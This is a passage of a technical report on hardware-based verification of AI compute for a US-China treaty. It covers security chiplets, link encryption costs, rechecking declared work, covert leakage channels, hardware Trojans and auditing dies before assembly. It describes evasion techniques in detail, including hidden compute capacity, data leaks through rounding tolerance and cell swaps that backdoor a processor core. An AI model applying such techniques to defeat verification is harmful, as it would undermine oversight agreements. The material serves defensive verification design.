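Both states could instead certify each security die. SPDM lets a device hold several certificate chains and keys, so each state could have its own root. SPDM also supports SM2, a Chinese national signature standard, alongside algorithms common in the West. A verifier could require valid signatures under both roots before accepting a report, so neither side would have to rely on the other's cryptography.

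SPDM's provisioning messages could help with issuing certificates. They let a die generate a key pair, send out a signing request and store the certificate it receives. Inspectors from both states could supervise this step at the packaging plant, and the private key would never have to leave the die. Each state would keep a register of the certificates it had signed, so finding an accelerator with an unlisted certificate would be grounds for an investigation.

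Revoking certificates is politically harder. A state that discovers a stolen key will want to cancel its certificate immediately. But if accelerators cannot run without a valid certificate, a state that can revoke certificates can also shut down a rival's data centres. Requiring both states to agree would prevent this, but a cheating state could then block the revocation of keys it had stolen.

Verification avoids most of this conflict because each state can stop believing reports from a suspect die and ask for an inspection without stopping the accelerator. If the die also enforces limits, the parties could let either state flag a certificate but require joint approval or an arbitrator's ruling before the accelerator stops. Rambus's design has the main security chiplet apply revocations consistently, but it assumes that a single authority sets the policy.

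The die also needs the latest revocation list, which the owner could withhold because it controls the die's network connection. The die could require a freshly signed list every few weeks and record a gap if none arrived, but this would need a clock or counter that the owner could not reset. If the die instead stopped the accelerator when no list arrived, a state could cause a shutdown by refusing to sign the next one.

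### What link encryption costs

Once the dies have session keys, they can encrypt everything that passes between them, but at accelerator speeds this takes a lot of hardware. AES processes data in 16-byte blocks, so a circuit that completes one block per cycle at 1 gigahertz handles 16 gigabytes per second. The table shows how many such circuits each end of a link would need and how much power both ends would use together. The power figures are based on an illustrative assumption of 1 picojoule per bit at each end.

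| Link | Data rate | AES circuits at each end | Power for both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCIe sideband | 800 Mb/s | 1, less than 1% busy | 0.0016 W |
| H100's links to neighbouring accelerators | 900 GB/s | 57 | 14 W |
| One HBM4 stack | 2 TB/s | 125 | 32 W |
| All the memory in an HBM4 package | 20 TB/s | 1,250 | 320 W |

On these assumptions, encryption would use more energy than the link itself. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) divides the target of 0.5 to 0.75 picojoules per bit among the transmitter, the receiver and their common circuits, with no allowance for encryption. Adding 2 picojoules per bit would raise the total to about four or five times the target. For a stacked UCIe-3D link, which has a target of 0.05 picojoules per bit, encryption would use 40 times as much energy as moving the data. The UCIe Consortium even removed error checking from those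 links to keep their circuits small.

Delay is easier to manage. AES with a 256-bit key takes 14 rounds, or about 14 nanoseconds at one round per cycle. In counter mode, the circuit encrypts a running count instead of the data, then combines the result with the data when it arrives. Both ends can encrypt the counts in advance, so the delay on the link can be much shorter.

For many of the security die's tasks, detecting changes to the data matters more than keeping it secret. The dies could leave the data readable and attach an authentication tag, which needs less circuitry than full encryption. A 16-byte tag on every 256 bytes would use about 6 per cent more bandwidth, and one on every 4 kilobytes would use 0.4 per cent more. Large tagged blocks suit bulk transfers between accelerators better than they suit memory, because a processor that needs a few dozen bytes would have to read the whole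 block to check the tag.

Encrypting logs, counter readings and halt commands would therefore use almost no power, and encrypting traffic between accelerators might use an acceptable amount. Encrypting all memory traffic could consume a substantial share of the accelerator's power. Ordinary memory stacks also have no private keys or encryption circuits, so memory makers would have to add both to the base die. A designer might reasonably leave the short wires to memory unencrypted and rely on the difficulty of reaching them inside the package.

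## What must still be taken on trust from the compute die?

Authentication can establish which compute die sent a reading, but a genuine die can still send false readings. If an adversary designed the compute die, a security die that works perfectly can still measure some things with its own circuits, such as elapsed time, supply voltage and the data on its own wires. It can also check some claims by repeating part of a calculation. It has to rely on the compute die's reports for everything else.

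| Evidence | How the security die gets it | What a hostile compute die could still conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Time, voltage and current | Measures it | How many operations the energy paid for |
| Contents of HBM, from a position on the memory path | Measures it | What the data are for |
| Traffic through the security die | Measures it | Traffic that takes another route |
| Results of declared operations | Checks a sample | False results outside the sample |
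| Kernels | Measures which ones the compute die fetches | Whether it runs them, and what else it runs |
| Performance counters and firmware hashes | Receives reports | Anything |

Designers can sometimes replace a chiplet's report with a measurement, as in *2.5D Root of Trust*, where circuits in the interposer identify each sender. The security die cannot measure arithmetic inside the compute die this way, because it has no circuits there.

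### Rechecking declared work

Petrie and Aarne suggest rechecking one of the 192 multiprocessors, or processing blocks, in a Blackwell GPU. The security die would need about 1/192 of the GPU's computing power to do this. In a package that draws 1,000 watts, the rechecking would use about 5 watts if the security die were as efficient as the compute die, and more if it were made in an older factory.

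Suppose the owner divides the declared work into blocks, each as large as the work one multiprocessor does in a millisecond. The GPU completes 192,000 blocks per second, and the security die has time to recheck 1,000 of them. A check could work like this:

1. The owner declares the operation and where its inputs and result are in memory.
2. The compute die writes the result to memory.
3. The security die decides at random, with probability 1/192, whether to recheck the block.
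4. If it selects the block, it repeats the calculation from the inputs and compares the results.

The blocks to be checked must be chosen at random after the compute die has produced its result. If the compute die could predict the selection, it could compute only those blocks correctly. The inputs must also stay in memory until the check is finished, although ordinary software often overwrites them quickly. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks could create vulnerabilities, while strict timing rules could rule out efficient ways of overlapping operations.

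A single false block goes undetected with probability 191/192, so the chance of catching at least one of 575 false blocks is 1 − (191/192)^575, or about 95 per cent. The chance is about 50 per cent for 133 false blocks and 99 per cent for 882.

These are small amounts of work, since the whole GPU completes 575 blocks in three milliseconds. An owner who falsified only one block in a million would reach the same 95 per cent risk of detection after about 50 minutes. A much weaker security die would also be enough. If it rechecked one block in 10,000, the owner could falsify about 30,000 blocks before the risk reached 95 per cent, but the GPU completes that many in less than a fifth of a second. The target of 1/192 is therefore higher than needed to catch fraud on the scale of a training run.

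These checks catch false claims about declared work, but they all pass if the compute die does every declared block correctly and also does hidden work. Rechecking limits hidden work only indirectly, by preventing the owner from skipping declared blocks to make time for it. Hidden work must therefore fit into the capacity that declared work leaves idle, which can be substantial because large training runs often use less than half of an accelerator's peak speed.

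Rechecking also shows that the arithmetic is correct, but not what it was for. Baker and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to detect code and data designed to mislead a verifier who reruns only part of the computation.

### Exact comparison and disguised data

The comparison in step 4 needs either a tolerance for rounding differences or an exact method of reproducing them. A tolerance can badly weaken the check. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) tested checks on a small AI processor that turned text into lists of numbers. A tolerance wide enough to accept the processor's genuine output let an attacker who controlled those numbers pass essentially every query in the test. Exact comparison worked because the processor gave identical output each time in the same configuration. Some proposals still rely on tolerances. For example, *Trusting What You Cannot See*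 (2026) describes a way for customers to rerun blocks of training or inference in a trusted execution environment that allows for small numerical differences between machines.

For inference on Nvidia GPUs, a tolerance is often unnecessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs gave identical results as long as the hardware model, software versions, number format and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions came from kernels that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of a GPU. For one part of a small language model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values.

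A security die could reproduce the rounding faster if its arithmetic circuits added numbers in the same order as the compute die's. Its designers would have to learn that order from the compute die's maker or work it out by testing the chip. Training is harder to reproduce, because the step that calculates corrections to the weights often adds numbers in no fixed order. Cankaya notes that fixed-order alternatives exist and that frontier developers already prefer them.

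Exact comparison also leaves less room for hidden data. If a tolerance left one bit free in every 16-bit number, an accelerator with 288 gigabytes of HBM could hide up to 18 gigabytes of data. With exact comparison, the compute die cannot alter any bit of a calculated value without risking detection. It can still hide data in inputs from outside, such as images or encrypted files, which nobody can recalculate. Petrie and Aarne suggest allowing small amounts of unexplained data in but logging the total, so that it cannot build up unnoticed.

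Rounding can even reveal some undeclared work. GPUs usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and Cankaya found that the batch's size often changes the rounding of every result in it. An undeclared request could therefore change the rounding of the declared output, which would show that the batch was larger than declared but not what the extra request contained. The effect disappeared when the GPU read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some newer software removes it altogether. The experiments also used ordinary GPUs, whereas an adversary who designed the compute die could make it round as if the batch were smaller.

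### Work that stays on the compute die

A security die on the path to HBM cannot observe activity in the compute die's own memory. In most GPUs this memory is small, but some accelerators depend on it. According to d-Matrix (2025), its Corsair accelerator has 2 gigabytes of on-die memory with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, compared with 400 gigabytes per second for the external memory. A monitor on the external memory would receive less than 0.3 per cent of the total traffic.

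Two gigabytes can hold a language model of nearly four billion weights at four bits each. The accelerator could run such a model for hours with little external traffic, so a rule against running a particular small model would be very hard to verify by monitoring the memory path. A power reading might show that the die was busy, but not which model it was running.

Training takes much more memory, commonly about 16 bytes per weight, so 2 gigabytes is enough to train a model with about 125 million weights. A model with a trillion weights would need the on-die memory of about 8,000 such accelerators, which would have to exchange data constantly. That traffic would cross the links between packages, where a security die can measure or block it. The gap therefore matters far less for a cap on large training runs than for rules about small models.

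Memory wipes offer a partial defence against data left over from undeclared work. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a server tray with Nvidia's GB200 processors would take about 43 minutes, and that wiping a GB200 system including its disks would take about 24 hours. A security die beneath the HBM could overwrite the HBM directly. To overwrite memory on the compute die, it would have to send random data and check that the compute die returns it. A correct reply shows that the compute die has at least that much memory, but it could have more. Cutting the power erases ordinary on-die memory, though a hostile designer could include cells that keep their contents.

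### Undeclared links

The security die can verify traffic only on the routes it controls. A hostile designer could add a second transmitter to the compute die, connected to wires that bypass the security die. A link fast enough for large-scale training would need many wires leaving the package, and an inspector could look for them on the circuit board. A slow link would be much harder to find. The compute die might not need a wire, since changes in its power use, heat or radio emissions can carry information.

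Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider this problem for a whole data centre. Their system records a hash of everything that enters or leaves, and relies on physical monitoring to ensure that no other connection exists. They think trying to stop every unrecorded bit is probably futile. They worry more about hidden computation whose results fit into a very small signal. For example, reporting which of 1,000 training settings worked best takes only ten bits.

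Declared output can also carry hidden signals. If the verifier checks language-model output with a tolerance, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token can conceal about 0.1 bits. An accelerator producing 2,000 tokens per second could then leak 200 bits per second, and a cluster of 200,000 such accelerators could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact comparison would close most of this channel, which is another reason to avoid tolerances.

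The building still needs physical monitoring, because even a perfect security die cannot detect a radio signal from the die next to it without a suitable sensor. A treaty might accept a leak of a few bits per second, which is too slow for training across packages. But negotiators would first have to decide which small results are worth protecting from such a leak.

### False counters and hidden capacity

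A hostile compute die could report a false count of its operations. Petrie and Aarne's proposed scheme for adding up operations across a cluster would then pass on a false number with a valid signature. To avoid this, the security die could ignore that count and multiply the running time by the accelerator's top speed.

However, the figure for top speed usually comes from the company that designed the chip, and the silicon may be capable of more. Cankaya notes that the die in Nvidia's A100 has 128 multiprocessors, of which 108 are active in the finished product; the H100 has 144, of which 132 are active. Makers switch off the rest so that they can sell dies with a few defects. If a hostile maker secretly left working spares available, an A100 could have up to 19 per cent more capacity than its specification states. An unlisted number format could add further capacity.

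Energy-based limits on the operation count have a similar weakness, because a hostile die could run inefficiently while the verifier measured its lowest energy per operation. A safer limit would be based on the most efficient known chips made with the same manufacturing process, plus a margin. It would not depend on the maker's figures, but it would be looser. If it were twice the true count, the verifier could rule out a violation only if an honest owner used no more than half of its allowance.

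### A compute die that ignores a stop command

A stop command sent over a data link works only if the compute die is built to obey it. If it isn't, the security die has to withhold something the compute die needs. But a compute die with its own memory and a hidden clock could keep working without HBM, external links or the official clock signal.

Cutting the power would stop everything, but that is hard to do inside the package. At the 1,250 amperes that a 1,000-watt accelerator may draw, a switch with only 20 millionths of an ohm of resistance would waste about 31 watts. The voltage regulators on the circuit board could cut the power more easily, but the owner has access to them.

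Petrie and Aarne's methods for permanently disabling an accelerator depend on the compute die to different degrees. One-time switches must be built into the die's design, so a hostile designer could make them ineffective. Destructive capacitors need no changes to the die. A more experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface that would destroy circuits with heat, whatever the die's designer had intended. Because destruction is irreversible, it is a suitable response to tampering but a poor way to handle an expired licence.

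### Which guarantees survive a hostile compute die?

Petrie aims for guarantees that do not rely on the integrity of the main accelerator die. Whether a chiplet beneath the HBM can achieve this depends on the guarantee:

| Guarantee | Does it survive? | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Declared results are correct | Yes, with a known chance of error | Unpredictable checks, preserved inputs and exact comparison |
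| HBM held certain data at a certain time | Yes | The chiplet reads the memory directly |
| The accelerator exchanged data only with declared partners | Not from the memory path alone | A security die controls every exit, and no undeclared link exists |
| Total operations stayed below a cap | Only as a loose upper limit | A limit on speed or energy that does not come from the maker |
| The accelerator did no other work | No | Large hidden jobs would still need HBM or external links |
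| Only approved firmware ran | No | The verifier would have to trust the compute die |
| The accelerator stops on command | Partly | The security die controls power, or the agreement needs only a block on memory or links |

Petrie's claim therefore holds for the correctness of declared work and the contents of HBM, but not for whether the accelerator did anything else. The guarantees about "executed workloads" in Petrie's abstract are sound if the term means workloads that the owner declares. An agreement that limits AI development also needs evidence about undeclared workloads.

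The security benefit of placing the chiplet beneath the HBM is uncertain. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne listed as an open question whether the defence would improve significantly if the security processor were on the HBM or the compute die instead of in the network controller. Placing the chiplet beneath the HBM does solve one problem they raise. A device on the circuit board has to read HBM through several other components, and a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify those readings.

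A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could also show that declared work is correct, without revealing its private inputs or requiring trust in the compute die. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares three ways to verify work: trusted execution environments are fast but require trust in the hardware vendor, running the same work with several providers requires only one of them to be honest, and zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted hardware but take a lot of computation. A zero-knowledge proof covers only the calculation that the owner chose to prove, so, like rechecking, it would not reveal undeclared work.

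The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes keeping the heavy computation off the device that collects the evidence. Small trusted devices would commit the owner to a record, and separate machines in an isolated facility would rerun samples from it. MIRI also proposes repeating the reruns on several different kinds of trusted device, so that a hidden fault is less likely to affect every check. A security die could divide the work the same way. It would then need only enough computing power to record hashes, but the owner would have to store the underlying data for later checks.

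### Who made the compute die

A verifier has much better reasons to believe a compute die's reports if its own side made the die. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia designs most accelerators in use. An American verifier checking Nvidia GPUs in a Chinese data centre could examine the design with Nvidia's help and give some weight to counters, firmware hashes and confirmations that a chip had stopped. The verifier would still need protection against physical tampering by the owner, and it would have to trust Nvidia, whose commercial interests may differ from the government's.

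When the verifier's side designed the compute die, the prover has more to fear from it than the verifier does. The die may contain a foreign backdoor that leaks secrets or stops the accelerator. A separate security die that both sides have audited could protect the prover by controlling what leaves the package. The verifier might be just as satisfied with a security block on the compute die, since its own side designed both. The main reason for a separate die is then to reassure the prover.

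If the prover's side made the compute die, the verifier should give the die's reports almost no weight. This would apply to an American verifier checking Huawei accelerators in China and to a Chinese verifier checking Nvidia GPUs in the United States. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into AI chips. The verifier can still use measurements, rechecks and control of external links. A malicious feature in the chip's design would also probably be present in every copy, so a single successful inspection or whistleblower could expose the whole scheme. That risk might deter a covert adversary.

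A treaty between the United States and China would have to work in both directions. If it accepted counters from Nvidia's chips as evidence, the United States would gain useful information about Nvidia GPUs in China, but China would have to take the same counters on trust in American data centres, so it would have little reason to agree. For both sides to verify the rules on equal terms, the rules would have to assume that the prover made the compute die. A cap on very large training runs could meet this condition if security dies controlled every link out of the package and the parties accepted a loose count of operations. A ban on a particular small model, or on a training method that fits inside one package, could not meet it.

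## Can rival states audit the security die before assembly?

If each state must assume the other's compute dies may be rigged, the security die is the only part of the package that both need to trust. Inspectors from both states can examine it before assembly without seeing the accelerator company's secrets.

Rival states would mainly be looking for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuitry. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues knew of no reported Trojan outside research (*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, 2023). The evidence on detection therefore comes from changes that researchers made themselves.

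### Size and manufacturing process

OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust maintained by the non-profit lowRISC with Google and other partners, gives an idea of how big a security die would be. Its Earl Grey chip has a small processor core called Ibex, circuits for encryption and signatures, and 128 kilobytes of main memory. The memory takes about 6 million transistors, at the usual six per bit, and the whole chip has roughly 10 to 30 million by a rough estimate. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion, more than 10,000 times as many. Much of a GPU consists of copies of the same few blocks, which makes its design easier to understand, but auditors would still have to check every copy because a Trojan could be in only one of them.

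Petrie and Aarne add that a dedicated security processor can be simpler than an accelerator because it doesn't need the same performance. It could therefore use an older manufacturing process, whose larger features are easier to examine under a microscope. More factories could also make it. China's SMIC and the American company GlobalFoundries, for example, both have 28-nanometre processes, while very few companies can make a modern compute die.

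However, a die made on an older process is easier to attack physically. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article on trustworthy chip supply chains, points out that smaller features make it harder both to probe a chip and to find Trojans in it. The states would have to decide how much resistance to physical attack to give up for an easier audit.

### From source code to layout

Engineers first describe a chip in source code, which specifies how data moves between storage elements and what happens to it on the way. Software converts the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then arranges the gates and wires to produce the layout, a file of the shapes in each layer of the chip. Auditors can check the design at each step.

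Source code is the easiest form of the design for people to understand, but code that passes every ordinary test can still contain a Trojan (a malicious circuit). If the Trojan activates only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, trying every number at a billion tests per second would take almost 600 years. *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness* says ordinary testing is unlikely to find Trojans because such testing concentrates on the chip's intended uses.

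AI is making such tests better at reaching unusual states. In *VeriSegue* (2026), language models wrote test programs for RocketChip, an open processor design. The programs reached at least three of four parts of the design that run only under rare conditions. Another automated method, given the same information about the chip's internal signals, scored zero out of 20. But the four parts were legitimate parts of the processor, and an adversary would try to make a trigger much harder to reach.

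Mathematical proof can cover every possible input. For example, auditors might prove that the signing key can never reach an output wire. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a very small chip with 902 one-bit storage elements. Of these, 288 came from designs checked by the proof software Lean, and the paper traces all 288 to the chip's layout. The other 614 came from code that AI agents wrote in the ordinary way. OpenTitan is far larger than this chip. Proofs also cover only the properties that someone thought to state, so a proof about the key's path through the logic does not rule out a leak through changes in power use.

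Auditors can check the netlist with an equivalence checker, a program that tests mathematically whether the netlist and the source code always produce the same outputs. A match does not show that the source code itself is safe. Each state could write its own checker to reduce its dependence on commercial design software. Takshashila Institution's *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* describes the design stage as particularly vulnerable because companies rely on such software and on circuit blocks from outside suppliers.

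Auditors also need to examine circuits added for factory testing. Sisejkovic and colleagues explain that outside design firms commonly add wiring and registers that let engineers test a chip's internal state. In a security die, an owner might use these circuits to read the keys. Auditors would have to confirm that the factory can disable this access permanently after testing.

Software can extract the circuit from the shapes in the layout and compare it with the netlist. Auditors can also look for empty space that a factory could use for a Trojan. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) explains that without such space, a factory would have to rearrange the existing circuits to add one. This could upset the chip's timing or extend the usual three-month production period, and either might expose the Trojan. Designers could fill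 the gaps with working circuits and test that they are still there after manufacture, but this would not prevent a factory from replacing one gate with another of the same size.

The layout is also the hardest part of the design to publish. Factories supply ready-made gates, called standard cells, in a design kit covered by a confidentiality agreement. According to Flashbots, the agreement also covers layouts made with the kit. OpenTitan and similar projects therefore publish much of their designs but not the layouts. The most advanced open kit that Flashbots found was for a 130-nanometre process. A chip made with such a process can cost 20 times as much as the same chip at 28 nanometres and be 5 to 10 times worse in power or speed. However, the states may not need full publication, because a factory could let inspectors from both sides study the kit and layout under a confidentiality agreement.

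### Masks and finished silicon

The factory uses the layout to make masks, the patterned plates through which it prints each layer. It first adjusts the shapes to compensate for how light blurs at such small scales, so the masks do not match the layout exactly. Inspectors would need to simulate what each mask prints and compare the result with the layout.

Checking the masks is efficient because one set can print very many dies. But the inspectors would also have to seal the masks between uses and make sure the factory did not use a second set. Even then, the masks do not determine the dose of dopants (the impurities that give transistors their electrical properties), which the factory also controls.

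Inspectors can check the finished silicon by taking samples apart. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuits from chips. Analysts usually remove one layer at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and stitch thousands of images together. Software then identifies the transistors and wires and reconstructs the netlist. The process destroys the chip and can require equipment worth millions of dollars.

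The research is also hard to build on. Karadağ and colleagues evaluated all 30 sets of published code, images or other materials and could reproduce the main results from only seven. They also report that the chips academics study are falling further behind modern manufacturing processes. That gap matters less for a security die made with an older process, and auditors who already have the layout only need to find differences from it.

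Taking a chip apart can't show whether someone has copied its private key. Flashbots rejects the common practice of creating the key elsewhere and writing it to the chip, because whoever creates it can keep a copy. It favours combining a random number generator on the chip with a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a key from manufacturing variations. If the chip generates its random key only after inspection, nobody who handled it earlier could have copied that key.

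### How often inspectors find altered cells

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known public test, which used four chips made with progressively smaller processes. One team created ten differences between each chip and its layout file, adding four cells and replacing six at random positions. A second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the exposed cells and compared them with the layout. It found all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip.

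In March 2026, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images with a new method. It compares the positions of vias, the small metal connections that appear as bright dots in the images. The table gives both sets of results for replaced cells:

| Process | Cells on the chip | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
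|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

On the 28-nanometre chip, the new method raised the detection rate from 50 to 100 per cent and lowered the false-alarm rate from 0.023 to 0.006 per cent of cells. It did much worse on the 65-nanometre chip, where it misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias and falsely flagged about 0.9 per cent of cells. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using the old and new methods together, since they tend to fail for different reasons.

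Finding all 24 replaced cells is limited evidence that the method is reliable. A method that missed 12 per cent of replacements would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 24. More importantly, the 2023 team chose its changes at random, while an attacker would choose the ones hardest to see.

Dorschel and colleagues therefore looked for cells that do different things but look the same. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with identical via patterns, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none. Most of the five pairs consisted of an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The new method missed a large share of swaps within the five 28-nanometre pairs. On the 65-nanometre chip, it missed up to about 20 per cent of swaps for eight of the ten most similar pairs, and about half for the other two.

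In 2023, Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* suggested that better microscopes and machine learning might find the changes the team had missed. The new results show that better images would solve only part of the problem, because the cells in the 28-nanometre library are more alike. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with smaller processes, though they studied only one library for each size. This is another reason to make the security die with an older process.

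Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, the processor core that OpenTitan uses, by swapping only two cells in a 28-nanometre version or three in a 65-nanometre version. The swaps made the core treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read secrets such as cryptographic keys. The researchers did not manufacture the altered chips. A test that tried a forbidden operation would have exposed this backdoor. A version with a hidden trigger could evade such a test, but it would need many more swaps.

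When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in the five look-alike pairs from the 28-nanometre design, its area grew by only 0.013 per cent, its delay by 0.047 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. A malicious factory could still insert one of these cells, but it would no longer match the cell that belonged there. The states should exclude these cells from a security die.

The rule does not cover every change a factory could make. The images show the cells but not the wiring above them, which inspectors would have to check by removing the layers one by one. A factory could also change the doping of a transistor without changing its shape. Some imaging methods can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive and difficult to apply to a whole die.

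Imaging time is a strong reason to keep the security die small. Photographing just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours. At that rate, an 8-square-millimetre die, the size Intel plans for its security chiplet, would take about 300 hours. The 814-square-millimetre compute die of an H100 would take three and a half years on one microscope, and probably longer because its features are smaller. With 20 microscopes, inspectors could photograph 60 security dies in about five weeks without destroying any accelerators. They would still have to confirm which die ended up in each finished package.

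### Combining the checks

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) considered threats from design through to manufacture and concluded that no single technique provides enough protection. They proposed several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips and production steps where an attack would do the most harm. A security die would belong in the strictest category, because a Trojan in it could undermine the verification of every accelerator that contains it. Rambus reports that the US National Security Agency also plans three levels of assurance for custom chips and published the first in August 2026.

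An attacker can look for a change that every check misses, so the checks' miss rates should not simply be multiplied. Three checks that each missed 30 per cent of Trojans would together miss only 2.7 per cent if they were independent. But a change in doping, for example, would not appear in the source code, netlist, layout or masks, or in ordinary images of the cells. An additional check is most useful if it can detect changes that the others cannot.

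Ilhan and colleagues also suggest neutral verification authorities, and ways for factories to share evidence without revealing confidential data. Rival states might accept a neutral authority that audits the die more readily than one that inspects AI work, because the die auditor would learn some of the factory's secrets but nothing about either side's models.

### Split manufacture and rival factories

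In split manufacture, one factory makes the transistors and another adds some or all of the wiring. US defence programmes have explored this as a way to keep either factory from learning the full design. It would help less with a security die, because the states would want to share the design. A factory with the complete netlist can work out where to put a Trojan even if it makes only the transistors. Splitting the work between rival states could still be useful if the second factory inspected the wafers before adding the wiring.

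More simply, each state could make its own version of the die from the same source code. The two factories would use different standard cells, so auditors would have to check two layouts. Each state would also have to protect its own factory. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, a researcher warns that spies could infiltrate an American factory or pressure its staff.

A package that contains both states' versions of the security die may be enough for verification. Each state could rely on the report from its own die, while the accelerator's owner used the other die to check that the report contained no secrets. This works only if both dies receive the same data and neither can send anything out without the other's approval.

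With only two dies, stopping an accelerator raises the same dilemma as revoking a certificate. If either state can act alone, it can sabotage the accelerator, but if both must agree, they can deadlock. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in the accelerator and letting the majority decide whether it runs. A single compromised processor could then neither stop the accelerator nor keep it running. But they warn that using several manufacturers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the accelerator.

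The third manufacturer would effectively have the deciding vote in any dispute between the two states, so both would try to influence it. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) ranks the severity of Trojan threats from colluding companies. Manufacturers in rival states are unlikely to conspire with each other, but either might conspire with the supposedly neutral third one. The circuit that counts the votes would need its own audit, because a Trojan there could override all three processors.

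Voting also takes up relatively little space. Three 8-square-millimetre dies would occupy 24 square millimetres, or about 3 per cent of the area of an H100's compute die. It protects against a Trojan from one factory but not against a flaw in the common design, which would affect all three dies in the same way. Separate designs would reduce that risk but require three full audits.

### Programmable logic

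A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made largely of identical logic blocks, whose function depends on a configuration file loaded after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the security functions on an FPGA. Its regular structure should make physical changes easier to spot, and the states could publish the configuration for anyone to audit.

An FPGA also makes it harder for the factory to choose a target for a Trojan. If the states choose at random among many equivalent configurations after the chip is finished, a factory that hid a Trojan in one logic block could not know whether that block would handle the signing key or an unimportant counter. Petrie and Aarne think this would make many Trojans impractical.

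The circuits that load the configuration and store the keys would still be fixed, so a factory could target those instead. Programmable logic also takes up much more area than fixed circuits with the same function. Both states would need to approve every change, as with the reprogrammable logic in Intel's design. A reasonable compromise is to use fixed circuits for key storage and updates, and programmable logic for functions that may need to change.

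### A flaw planted by a design partner

If rival states design the die jointly, each could plant a weakness that looks like an honest mistake. The die could then pass every later check, because the netlist, layout and silicon would all match the flawed source code. The 2023 and 2026 imaging studies assume that the original design contains no planted weakness, so they don't cover this threat.

One precedent from cryptography is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards body NIST published in 2006 and that the National Security Agency had helped to develop. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose two of its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The design had always been public, but reviewers could not tell from it whether anyone had the secret number.

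A state that planted an ordinary bug to cheat would run the risk that its rival could find the bug and use it too. A weakness like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG avoids this risk because only the holder of a secret can exploit it. Auditors should therefore be particularly suspicious of unexplained constants, random number generators and cryptographic code.

Some of these functions can be designed so that neither state has to trust the other. For example, each state could supply its own random number generator, and the die could combine their outputs with an exclusive-or operation, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. The result is unpredictable as long as one generator is sound and the other's output cannot depend on it. The double signatures suggested for certificates would similarly protect against a weak algorithm. But both states would still rely on the same circuit to combine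 the random numbers and the same code to interpret the accelerator's data.

Starting from an established open design would limit what a partner could add. OpenTitan's code has been public since 2019, so auditors could focus on changes made for the treaty. Chinese auditors would still want to examine the original code, because Western organisations led its development. Flashbots suggests gradually increasing the reward for finding a flaw, which would also give the states a rough estimate of the cost of a successful attack.

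The states could give separate teams time to attack the design before approving it for manufacture. This would be well worth a delay, because a flaw in the fixed circuits would remain in every accelerator already built. The states could correct only some mistakes later, through firmware or programmable logic.

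## How can inspectors confirm which die is in a finished package?

Examining one security die doesn't tell auditors what is inside a particular accelerator package. The packaging plant could substitute a look-alike die. It could also install the genuine die but route the accelerator's signals around it, so that the die's reports are accurate but describe an idle link. Once the package is sealed, neither change is visible from the outside.

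Most inspection methods destroy a sample chip or require sending the chip to a distant laboratory, so the chip in the final product may not be the one that was inspected. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, calls this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. Labels are little help. Huang once dissolved the casings of memory cards all labelled with the same brand and capacity, and found a wide variety of chips inside.

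### Supervised assembly and custody records

The most direct method is to watch the die being packaged. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 8,600 dies of 8 square millimetres, so roughly 120 wafers could supply a million accelerators. Inspectors from both states could follow that many wafers from the factory to the packaging plant. They would record each die's position on the wafer, every person or machine that handled it, and the serial number of its package.

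The records also have to cover waste. A package that fails its final test still contains a genuine security die, and someone could remove that die and use it to impersonate others. Inspectors would need to count failed packages and watch the plant destroy them.

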